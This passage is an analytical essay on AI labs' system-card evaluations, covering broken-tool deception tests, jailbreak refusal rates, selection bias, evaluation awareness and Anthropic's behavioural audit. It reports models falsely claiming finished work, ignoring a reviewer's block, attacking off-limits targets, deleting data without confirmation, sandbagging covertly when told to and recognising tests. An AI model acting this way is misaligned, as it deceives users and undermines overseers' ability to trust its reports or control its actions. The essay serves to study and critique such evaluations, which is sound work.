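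OpenAI could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, one with broken-tool tasks and one without, and comparing them on Browsing Broken Tools. If the copy trained without those tasks improved nearly as much, what it learned from coding tasks and missing images would have carried over to broken tools. OpenAI could more easily publish which of the 11 coding obstacles appeared in training and compare gains on those obstacles with gains on the rest.

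### The cards from March to July 2026

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI measured deception differently. It took conversations representative of recent ChatGPT use, had the new model write the last reply and counted deceptive behaviours. These included the behaviours from the GPT-5 card and two OpenAI had observed in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid citations. OpenAI used the results mainly to look for large declines.

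OpenAI reported in April that GPT-5.5's rates were higher than GPT-5.4's on some of these measures and lower on others. Fabricated facts seemed to have increased, but OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details from conversations had produced false positives. It also acknowledged meaningful bias in the estimates.

In July, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. The forecast is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the model handles broken tools, because tools presumably work in most ordinary conversations. A model could improve overall and still respond badly whenever a tool fails.

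The same card contains signs that Sol did respond badly to broken tools. OpenAI examined cases in its Flaky Tools tests that a monitor had missed when it could read only the model's reasoning. Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable but often treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds or planned to be open about it. Its final answer might still present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. OpenAI was studying how well the monitor worked, so these observations do not show which model gave false reports more often.

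OpenAI also described a case from its own use of Sol. The model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When a user challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had just inserted the expected answer. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi concluded from the same card that Sol had "a lying problem".

### The September tests

With Astra, OpenAI reported two tests of deception that put models in difficult situations. One, Coding Deception, checks a model's final response to a coding task for misleading statements, including false claims about completed actions, tool access, checks it ran and ongoing background work. The GPT-5 card has a test with the same name, but OpenAI describes it differently. The 2025 tasks for GPT-5 contained an obstacle the model could not overcome, whereas OpenAI says only that it selected the 2026 tasks for Astra to elicit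 dishonest behaviour.

Broken Search Tool gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge this.

OpenAI published the first results with Astra on 3 September. On 22 September, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and reported results from "slightly updated" versions of both tests, part of a wider revision of its alignment tests. A week later, it added results for dots, always-on agents powered by Astra.

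| Date | Test | Setting | Reasoning effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Coding Deception | Coding task with an insurmountable obstacle | Not stated with the scores | o3 47%, gpt-5-thinking 17% |
| August 2025 | Browsing Broken Tools | Faulty browsing tool | Not stated with the scores | o3 61%, gpt-5-thinking 11% |
| 3 September 2026 | Coding Deception | Tasks likely to elicit dishonesty | Maximum | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate 4 times Astra's |
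| 3 September 2026 | Broken Search Tool | Search unavailable | Maximum | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate 10 times Astra's |
| 22 September 2026 | Coding Deception, updated | Tasks likely to elicit dishonesty | Maximum | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate nearly 8 times GPT-6 Sol's |
| 22 September 2026 | Broken Search Tool, updated | Search unavailable | Maximum | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate nearly 16 times GPT-6 Sol's |
| 29 September 2026 | Broken Search Tool | Search unavailable | Maximum | GPT-5.6 Sol 77.8%, Astra 1.6% |
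| 29 September 2026 | Broken Search Tool | Search unavailable, simulated time budget | Time budget from 4 minutes to one year | Astra 2.5% to 3.3% |

The ratios for Coding Deception do not show whether Astra is more honest than GPT-5 was. A ratio of four could mean 4% for Sol and 1% for Astra, or 68% and 17%. In the second case, Astra's rate would equal gpt-5-thinking's rate from 2025, though the two rates would come from different tests.

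OpenAI ran the September tests without its standard developer prompt, a set of instructions in its own products meant to prevent this kind of deception. ChatGPT users should therefore encounter it less often than it occurred in the tests. Developers who use the models without a similar prompt are closer to the test conditions.

It is also unclear how far Astra's low rate reflects general honesty. OpenAI says it built two other tests in the suite after Astra's training ended, but it does not say this about Coding Deception or Broken Search Tool. If Astra's training included tasks with a disabled search tool, as GPT-5's did, its 1.6% rate, like GPT-5's 11%, may partly reflect practice on similar tasks.

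### Did the fault return?

The failure rates of 11% for gpt-5-thinking and 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from tests that count different things, so they don't establish a sevenfold increase. In 2025, a response failed if the grader classified it as deceptive, whereas in 2026 it failed if it did not mention that search was unavailable. A model that answers correctly from memory without mentioning the search tool fails the newer test but might pass the older one, because it has made no false claim.

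This difference alone could produce both figures. Suppose that a model receives 100 tasks with a broken search tool:

| Response | Number | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it could not search | 22 | pass | pass |
| Answers from memory and does not mention search | 67 | pass | fail |
| Falsely claims to have searched | 11 | fail | fail |
| **Failure rate** | | **11%** | **78%** |

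The counts are hypothetical, and OpenAI's 2025 grader may have treated some silent answers as deceptive. But the counts show that the same model could have scored about as well as gpt-5-thinking on one test and as badly as Sol on the other.

Testing at maximum reasoning effort may also have raised Sol's September rate. OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts contributed to its misbehaviour in coding tasks. It is also unclear which version of Sol OpenAI tested. ChatGPT received a new version in August, while the coding tool Codex kept the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI refers only to "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its descriptions of the September tests.

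Some evidence suggests that the fault returned, at least in part. OpenAI calls Broken Search Tool a "very simple evaluation", and Astra's score shows that a model can pass it almost every time. A model that had thoroughly learned to report broken tools should not fail more than three-quarters of the tasks, even under a strict rule. The false claims that OpenAI found in Sol's work also resemble o3's. OpenAI may have changed or dropped the training on impossible tasks after GPT-5, or later training for persistence may have weakened its effect. OpenAI does not say whether either happened.

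The published scores cannot settle the question because OpenAI reports no model's results on both tests. It could do so by running gpt-5-thinking and Astra on both, with the same settings and the original graders. GPT-5's score on the September test would be the most informative:

| gpt-5-thinking on the September test | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| About 11% | The fault became much more common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
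| About 40% | The September test is stricter, and Sol is also worse than GPT-5 |
| About 78% | The stricter test can explain the whole increase |

Astra's score on the 2025 test would show whether OpenAI has made progress since GPT-5. If Astra also gave deceptive responses in about 11% of cases, its advantage over GPT-5 on the newer test would come from admitting failures that the older test did not count. Running Sol on the 2025 test would show whether it makes more openly false claims than GPT-5 or mostly omits that search failed.

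If OpenAI kept GPT-5's original answers, it could start by regrading them by the September rule, which would take even less work. That would not account for changes in the tasks or settings, but it would show how many of the apparently honest answers had failed to mention that the tool was broken. Outsiders could run a rough comparison themselves if they had a set of questions that require current information, access to the old and new models, and a search tool that always fails.

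### How a ratio of 10 became 49

On 3 September, OpenAI reported that Sol's failure rate on Broken Search Tool was 10 times Astra's. The rates it gave on 29 September, 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, imply a ratio of about 49. A small drop in Astra's failure rate could explain the increase, even if Sol's rate did not rise.

Since Sol cannot fail more than 100% of the tasks, a ratio of 10 means that Astra's original rate was at most about 10%. If Sol's rate was already 77.8%, Astra's was about 7.8% and fell by roughly six points when OpenAI ran the updated test. Alternatively, Astra's rate may have been 1.6% all along, with Sol's rising from 16% to 77.8%. That seems less likely, because the September revision changed Sol's rates on two related tests by only about two and four points.

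Ratios become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero because a few failures make up a large share of it. OpenAI does not state how many tasks the test contains. If it collected the same number of responses in every setting, the smallest number that fits all the rates it published on 29 September is 365. Sol would then have failed 284 times and Astra six times. The table keeps Sol's result fixed and changes only Astra's:

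| Astra's failures out of 365 | Astra's rate | Ratio of Sol to Astra | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7.7% | 10 | 70 |
| 12 | 3.3% | 24 | 75 |
| 9 | 2.5% | 32 | 75 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 47 | 76 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 95 | 77 |
| 0 | 0% | undefined | 78 |

Three fewer failures would double the ratio from 47 to 95 but increase the difference by less than one point. (The ratio for six failures is 47 instead of 49 because OpenAI rounded the published rates.)

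The confidence intervals show the same problem. For two independent samples of size n, with a failures by the older model and b by the newer one, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio is approximately:

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n)

With a = 284, b = 6 and n = 365, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.41, nearly all of it from the term 1/b. The 95% interval is about 21 to 105 for the ratio and about 72 to 81 percentage points for the difference between the rates. Sol and Astra probably received the same tasks, so a paired calculation would be more exact, but with only six failures the ratio would remain uncertain.

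Even a change of setting can halve the ratio between Sol's and Astra's failure rates. When Astra had a simulated deadline of 30 minutes or four hours, along with tools to check the time and wait, its failure rate was 3.3%. Sol's rate of 77.8% is about 24 times that. Astra's increase from 1.6% to 3.3% could easily be due to chance, since with 365 responses in each setting, it would mean 12 failures instead of six.

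The ratio for GPT-6 Sol can mislead readers in the same way. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was also 77.8% on 22 September, "nearly 16 times" puts GPT-6 Sol at about 5%. That is about three percentage points above Astra's rate, and both rates are more than 70 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. A reader who saw only the ratios of 16 and 49 might conclude that Astra was far more reliable than GPT-6 Sol.

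## GPT-6 Astra and tests built from older models' failures

OpenAI published the broken-tool test result, among many others, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI claims that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is "better aligned", meaning that it stays within its authorised scope and respects restrictions more reliably. Some of the gaps between the two models are large. On one set of jailbreak prompts about biology, Sol refused 5.8% of the requests and Astra refused 97.3%.

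OpenAI's attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Building a test from cases that an earlier model got wrong is called selection on past failures. This exaggerates the earlier model's failure rate, so its successor can look better even if it hasn't improved.

### Tests that start from earlier failures

The fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. GPT-Red was one of the attackers. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol both score low on the set. OpenAI calls the low scores "expected" because the attackers targeted earlier models.

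The Production Benchmarks and the simulated mental-health conversations also start from cases that existing models handled badly, but OpenAI does not say which models. The comparison between Sol and Astra is reasonably fair if the cases came from models older than both, such as GPT-4o and o3, but it puts Sol at a disadvantage if they include Sol's own failures.

OpenAI tests for factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Repeated errors fall almost automatically, because a new model that makes just as many mistakes will usually make different ones. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Choosing conversations in which earlier models failed would produce this pattern,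 but training that corrected the reported errors could produce it too. Astra's result is more informative than the drop in repeated errors, because Astra made substantially fewer errors of any kind than Sol.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card contains "barely any details" about the benchmark and doesn't even give the number of items. Readers therefore can't tell whether earlier models' failures influenced the benchmark's design.

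Selection can also happen while a developer designs a test. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent comes across a message board with improper instructions, such as a request to disclose private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to bring out misbehaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI does not say which model it used for the revisions, but if it kept revising until Sol failed often, Sol's high rate partly reflects when OpenAI stopped.

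### A 90% reduction with no improvement

Suppose that an old model and a new model each fail a random 10% of 10,000 prompts. They are equally safe, but they fail on different prompts:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| **Old model fails** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The developer now builds a test from the 1,000 prompts that the old model failed. The new model fails 100 of them, so failures seem to have fallen by 90%. The test leaves out the 900 prompts that only the new model fails. A test built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result, with the old model failing 100 of its 1,000 prompts.

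The bias is smaller if the models share weaknesses, as successive models often do. If the new model also failed 600 of the 1,000 selected prompts, failures would appear to have fallen by 40%.

Selection also makes a real improvement hard to recognise. If the new model's true failure rate were 5% and its failures were again unrelated to the old model's, it would fail 50 of the selected prompts. The apparent reduction would be 95%, barely more than the 90% for a model that had not improved.

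### What rerunning the old model corrects

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of its past failures happened by chance. A developer that counts all 1,000 selected prompts as failures of the old model includes these chance failures. Running the old model on the prompts again corrects for this, because the model will pass many of the prompts it failed by chance.

A rerun does not remove weaknesses that are specific to the old model. The table continues the example, in which neither model is safer than the other:

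| Cause of the old model's 1,000 failures | Old model's failures on rerun | New model's failures | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chance | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Half chance, half fixed weaknesses | 526 | 100 | 81% |
| All fixed weaknesses | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

In the middle row, each model always fails its own random set of 500 prompts and fails any other prompt about 5% of the time. The rerun removes nearly half of the old model's failures but lowers the apparent reduction only from 90% to 81%, so most of the bias remains.

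A developer can avoid the bias by testing both models on a new sample of prompts that it did not select using any model's results. If the sample produces too few failures, the developer can instead compare the two models on prompts that a third model fails. Some bias remains if the old model resembles the third model more closely than the new one does.

Models from other companies provide a rough check on whether task selection explains a newer model's better score. The launch announcement reports results on computer-use tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit misbehaviour. The failure rate was 22.0% for Sol, 2.4% for Astra and 18.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose failures probably played no part in the selection. If the tasks had exploited weaknesses peculiar to Sol, Fable 5 should have done much better than Sol. Selection therefore probably explains little of Astra's advantage on this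 test.

### The jailbreak scores

OpenAI printed 95% confidence intervals with its jailbreak scores, which it had rarely done in earlier cards. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused, without the safeguards that surround the model in production:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's highest possible score on the held-out half | Astra's lowest possible score on the held-out half |
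|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 11.6% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 20.6% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 100% | 83.0% |

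The intervals are narrow and far apart, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain the gaps. But the intervals do not account for bias in how the prompts were selected. If the attackers found prompts that exploit Sol's particular weaknesses, adding more such prompts would only make the biased estimate more precise.

To guard against overlap with training, OpenAI also had half the prompts in each category written by a held-out attacker, which it had not used to generate training data. OpenAI does not give separate scores for the two halves, but the last two columns show the limits implied by the overall scores. For high-risk biology, Astra refused at least 94.6% of the held-out attacker's prompts, even if all its failures were in that half, while Sol refused at most 11.6%. Astra was therefore better on the held-out half in three of the five categories. It very probably was in the other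 two as well, since the limits assume an extreme split, but this can't be proved from the published scores.

The results against the held-out attacker show that Astra did not merely learn to recognise the attacks in its training. The selection bias remains, though, because this attacker's prompts were also meant to defeat older models. It is unclear how strong the bias is. Sol refused most of the cybersecurity prompts, so OpenAI can't have kept only attacks that reliably work on Sol.

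Sol's low scores in biology may partly reflect which models the attackers targeted. On the high-risk prompts, Sol refused 5.8% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 11.5%, with no overlap between their intervals. Yet in July, OpenAI found the two models similar in a test with attacks that adapt over several messages. OpenAI could measure the effect of targeting by testing a model that no attacker had targeted, perhaps GPT-5.2. If that model also refused only about 10% of the biology prompts, the attacks would work on older models generally, and Astra's score would reflect a real gain. If it refused 60%, much of the gap would come from the choice of targets.

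Other results suggest that most of the gain is real. OpenAI tested both models on biology requests taken from synthetic data, red-teaming and production. On the severe requests, the safe-response rate rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra. That is a gain of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 88 points on the severe biology jailbreaks, but the failure rate fell by more than 95% in both tests. Astra still answered 97.8% of harmless biology requests, compared with 98.9% for Sol, so it did not achieve this by refusing everything.

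Attacks that adapt to the model being tested are also less prone to selection bias than a fixed list of prompts. In OpenAI's test of this kind, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so the pass rate falls as the number of attempts rises. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a model withstands 20 attempts 82% of the time and 100 attempts 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in Astra's training.

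Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tested Sol and Astra with 1,810 prompt injections from competitions held up to April 2026, before OpenAI released either model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tests of respecting restrictions

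The claim that Astra is better aligned rests partly on three tests of whether a model respects restrictions while working on a task. OpenAI ran the tests without its system-level safeguards and reported results at maximum reasoning effort.

Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can block a command. One test starts just after Auto-review has blocked one. Sol disregarded the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, Respecting Warnings, the model meets a restriction in its working environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to get past the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations are low-stakes.

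OpenAI developed the remaining test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of offensive cybersecurity, and planted a tempting but off-limits target near each one. Sol attacked the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

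OpenAI built the Auto-review and warnings tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have been trained on them. OpenAI does not say the same of the off-limits target test, but it does say that it created no training tasks to imitate that test or the incident. Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. These results are much stronger evidence than a low score on behaviour that training directly rewarded, such as GPT-5's sycophancy score.

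A test built after training can still favour the newer model, because the developer already knows how the older one misbehaves. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 and was sometimes too persistent. The September tests cover much the same fault, which is the right choice for finding out whether OpenAI fixed it. The results suggest that it largely did in the situations tested.

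Showing that Astra is better aligned overall requires testing situations in which Sol behaved well, since Astra might have new faults there. It also requires tests that OpenAI did not design around Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra attacking out-of-scope targets in a different simulated setting. Sol is also a weak baseline, so some of Astra's improvement may only be a return to GPT-5.5's level. GPT-5.5's scores on the same three tests would show how much.

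### The revisions of 22 September

The slight update of 22 September, which changed both deception tests, also covered the three tests of restrictions, and OpenAI scored Astra on them again. Together with the launch announcement, this gives three sets of figures for two of the tests:

| Publication | GPT-5.6 Sol disregards the reviewer's refusal | GPT-5.6 Sol attacks the off-limits target | Astra, both tests |
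|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, 3 September | 0.29% | 48.2% | 0% |
| System card, 3 September | 5% | 55.4% | 0% |
| Updated tests, 22 September | 7.3% | 59.6% | 0% |

Astra did better than Sol every time, so its lead does not depend on the details OpenAI changed. The size of the lead is less certain, because Sol's rate of disregarding the reviewer rose by 2.3 percentage points, nearly half its earlier value, and its rate of attacking the off-limits target rose by 4.2 points. Reporting that Astra had "100% fewer" failures would be accurate for all three rows but would hide these changes.

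OpenAI does not explain what it updated or how many runs it made. With 300 runs per version, both increases would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 runs, they would be more than four standard errors, and the updates would be the likely cause.

The 0.29% in the launch announcement probably counts only the most serious violations, because OpenAI reports in the card that in 0.3% of runs Sol went further than disregarding the refusal. That figure is legitimate, but it suggests that Sol almost never had this fault, although the broader count, also legitimate, puts it at one run in twenty. It is harder to explain why the announcement gives 48.2% for the off-limits target when OpenAI published the 55.4% on the same day.

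The revision is a limited check on stability because the same company ran similar tests with the same basic design, so any selection bias would appear in both versions. In the updated results, the off-limits target and reviewer tests are already close to saturation. None of the three GPT-6 models attacked the target, and only Luna ever tried to get round the reviewer. Respecting Warnings still separates the models. GPT-6 Sol did only modestly better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI says it used the same types of data and training for GPT-6 Sol as for Astra.

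### Why evaluation awareness makes a low failure rate ambiguous

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. A low failure rate may mean that a model behaves well in general, or only when it recognises a test. OpenAI has acknowledged on its alignment research site that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

An invented example shows how awareness alone can produce an apparent improvement. Both models fail 10% of the time when they believe a situation is real and never fail when they recognise a test:

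| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests recognised | 20% | 60% |
| Failure rate when the model recognises a test | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate otherwise | 10% | 10% |
| **Measured failure rate** | **8%** | **4%** |
| **Failure rate in real use** | **about 10%** | **about 10%** |

The measured rate halves because the new model is better at spotting tests. In real use, where neither model has reason to suspect a test, they are equally unsafe.

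Awareness of being tested can also raise a failure rate, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake may act carelessly. In the test with the off-limits target, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the trap had been built. Sol may therefore have made some of its attacks on the assumption that they would do no real harm, in which case its 55.4% rate would overstate the danger in real use.

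A failure rate of zero is harder to attribute to test recognition than a low rate is. The new model in the example would still fail 4% of its tests, because it doesn't recognise them all. Suppose a model has no failures in 300 runs and recognises the test in 180 of them. The other 120 runs still count as evidence, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.5%, compared with up to 1% if all 300 runs counted. This calculation works only if the developer can tell in which runs the model recognised the test.

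OpenAI tries to do this by having another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the written reasoning for "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Cases in which the tested model seems to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result are counted separately as "oversight gaming". For runs with good behaviour, this second measure is the relevant one, because it concerns whether the model behaved well because of the test. Astra's rates were higher than Sol's on some tests and lower on others. OpenAI cautions that the method cannot establish what caused the behaviour, and says that tests with metagaming can be treated much like tests a model saw in training.

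A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, and this is a greater problem with Astra than with Sol. Astra's reasoning is shorter and reveals misbehaviour less often, and Astra has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI instructed the models on the form or content of their reasoning, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. The rate at which a model mentions being tested is therefore a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test. Even this minimum is high in some settings. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its runs at maximum reasoning effort.

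Some OpenAI staff share these doubts. The AI publication Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks it dislikes. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to give wrong answers and hide the fact, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This shows that Astra can underperform covertly when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Transformer also judged that the card's extensive results suggest Astra is better aligned than its predecessors.

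OpenAI added several caveats to the card on 9 September, six days after launch. It clarified which tests it had built after training and stated that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It described the test with the off-limits target as limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involves only two planted services and unusually difficult problems. The card's summary of the alignment claim now includes the phrase "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness", which was not in the safety overview of 3 September. OpenAI also removed a comparison plot from the section on metagaming "to reduce confusion" and recorded the removal in the change log.

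The revised card advises reading the zero rates alongside broader tests that still reveal failures, including replayed coding tasks and simulated office work. In the office simulations, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases without the policy that tells a model when to ask for approval, compared with 18.8% for Sol. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol.

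## Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Claude models

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit covers dozens of kinds of misbehaviour, whereas each of OpenAI's tests of whether Astra respects restrictions targets only one. In the audit, one AI model sets up a situation and plays everyone in it except the Claude model being tested. Claude responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic calls the audit its "single largest source of evidence about model behavior".

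The audit grew from about 600 scenarios in that card, from November 2025, to about 1,600 in the Opus 5 card of July 2026, and Anthropic changed the models that run it for each new card. It also retests older models for every card. Comparisons within a card are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between cards.

### How a session works

A session starts with a scenario description, which Anthropic's researchers usually write by hand. Some scenarios are attempts at misuse, some give the tested model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine requests. An investigator model reads the description and sets up the scenario. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and make up their results. It can also insert harmful replies as if the tested model had written them, a technique called prefill, to see whether the tested model continues in the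 same way. The investigator can rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.

The judge then scores the transcript on several dozen traits, and Anthropic averages the scores for each trait over all sessions. Lower scores are better for harmful traits.

In one session from the Opus 5 card, the system had reminded the model that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The user had asked it to "clean up the batch" one turn earlier. Opus 5 quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that the earlier request counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic uses the session to illustrate "ignoring explicit constraints", a trait on which Opus 5 scored slightly worse than the older Mythos 5.

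### What an average score can hide

Anthropic presents the scores as bar charts. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a web summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives approximate values from the charts on a scale of 1 to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.4 for misaligned behaviour overall.

An average of 1.05 over 2,300 sessions could mean that 115 sessions scored 2 and the rest scored 1. It could also mean that 13 sessions scored the maximum of 10, which would be far more worrying. Anthropic similarly notes in the Opus 4.6 card that a model that gives detailed guidance on chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. An appendix to that card has charts that separate severity from frequency.

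Percentage reductions are also ambiguous on a scale that starts at 1. For misaligned behaviour in coding sandboxes (isolated computers with real tools), Mythos Preview scored about 1.38 and earlier models scored between 1.84 and 2.0. Its score is 25% to 31% lower than theirs, but its distance from the best possible score, 1, is 55% to 62% smaller. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports an improvement of over 60% on Opus 4.1 in overall misaligned behaviour but doesn't explain which calculation it used.

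### Five versions of the audit

| Card | Scenarios | Sessions per model | Investigators | Judges | Older models in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | about 600 | about 1,800 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | about 770 | about 2,400 | Opus 4.5 (helpful-only) | Opus 4.5 (helpful-only) | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 |
| Mythos Preview | about 1,150 | 2,300 | Opus 4.6 (helpful-only), Mythos Preview | The same two | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
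| Opus 4.8 | about 1,300 | 2,600 | Opus 4.7 (helpful-only), Mythos Preview | The same two | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 5 | about 1,600 | about 3,200 | Opus 4.8 (helpful-only), Mythos | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 |

All five cards show 95% confidence intervals, which OpenAI's cards mostly lack. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow if Anthropic treated two or three sessions from the same scenario as independent, which isn't clear from the chart captions.

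The cards give the total number of scenarios but don't list which were added or removed. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says it used "the same version" of the audit as for Mythos Preview, although it had replaced one of the two investigators and the number of scenarios had risen by about 150. Anthropic describes only 23 new scenarios, which continue real sessions that offered a good opportunity to undermine its safety work. The Opus 5 audit has 163 scenarios of this kind.

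Anthropic also changes which traits it scores and how it defines them. Up to Opus 4.8, sycophancy meant unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. For Opus 5, it means excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model that apologises too much may now score worse. Anthropic scored help with explosives in the Mythos Preview card, left it out of the list for Opus 4.8 and restored it in a different form for Opus 5. "Brazenly misaligned behavior", which covered consistently bad conduct even without leading prompts, appears for Opus 4.5 but not for Opus 4.6.

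Rerunning the older models largely corrects for such changes. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 card that it tests every model with the same investigators, judges and instructions, but a footnote describes an exception. Users of Opus 4.6 can't start a reply and have the model complete it, as they could with earlier models. Anthropic therefore told the judge not to count Opus 4.6's behaviour after such half-written replies towards many of the traits. This is reasonable for estimating the risk of misuse, since outsiders can't use the technique on the new model. It is less suitable for assessing whether the model itself improved, because the instruction could lower the new model's score without any change in its behaviour.

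The Mythos Preview audit also selects partly on past failures, because some scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. Anthropic acknowledges this bias but expected it to be small and mainly to favour Sonnet 4.6, which produced none of those sessions. It also found that the results varied little between source models.

### How the score of an unchanged model can move

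Anthropic scores every transcript on every trait, even when the trait has little to do with the scenario. The Opus 5 card gives the example of a conversation about personal finance, which the judge also scores for harmful sexual content. A model's average score on a trait therefore depends on the mix of scenarios.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenarios involve fraud, and a model averages 4 for fraud in those and 1 in the rest. Its overall fraud score is 1.30. If the developer adds 400 scenarios unrelated to fraud, the score falls to 1.21, although the model's behaviour has not changed. For this reason, Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and are often hard to interpret in absolute terms.

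Other changes push scores in the opposite direction. In the audit for Opus 4.6's own system card, the scored sessions used simulated tools. In a separate pilot, Anthropic gave the model a sandboxed computer with a graphical interface, and the investigator got it to put instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Such failures were absent or much rarer in text-only sessions. Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. From Mythos Preview onwards, sessions with real sandboxed computers count towards the main scores, so Opus 4.6 may well have scored worse on misuse as a baseline in April than it did as a new model in February.

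Opus 4.6 also appears repeatedly in results from outside testers, which Anthropic gives as numbers. In February, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions. In the Mythos Preview card, outside testers report 0% in one kind of test and 0.5% in another. Opus 4.6 could tell simulated sessions from real ones 80% of the time in February, and 76% and 80% of the time in two later experiments. These shifts are small but large enough to change a ranking. An early version of Mythos Preview scored 78% and 74% in the later experiments, so it was slightly better than Opus 4.6 at recognising tests in the first and worse in the second.

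The rankings in Anthropic's audits have been more stable than the audits' changing design might suggest. In the Opus 4.8 card, Opus 4.8 is broadly level with Mythos Preview. In June, *Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic then compares Opus 5 mainly with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Beating those three does not establish that Opus 5 is better aligned than Mythos Preview, which had been slightly ahead of Mythos 5.

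### From "most robustly aligned" to "comparable"

| Model | Anthropic's wording | A qualification in the same card |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date" | New methods revealed faults that earlier assessments could not have detected |
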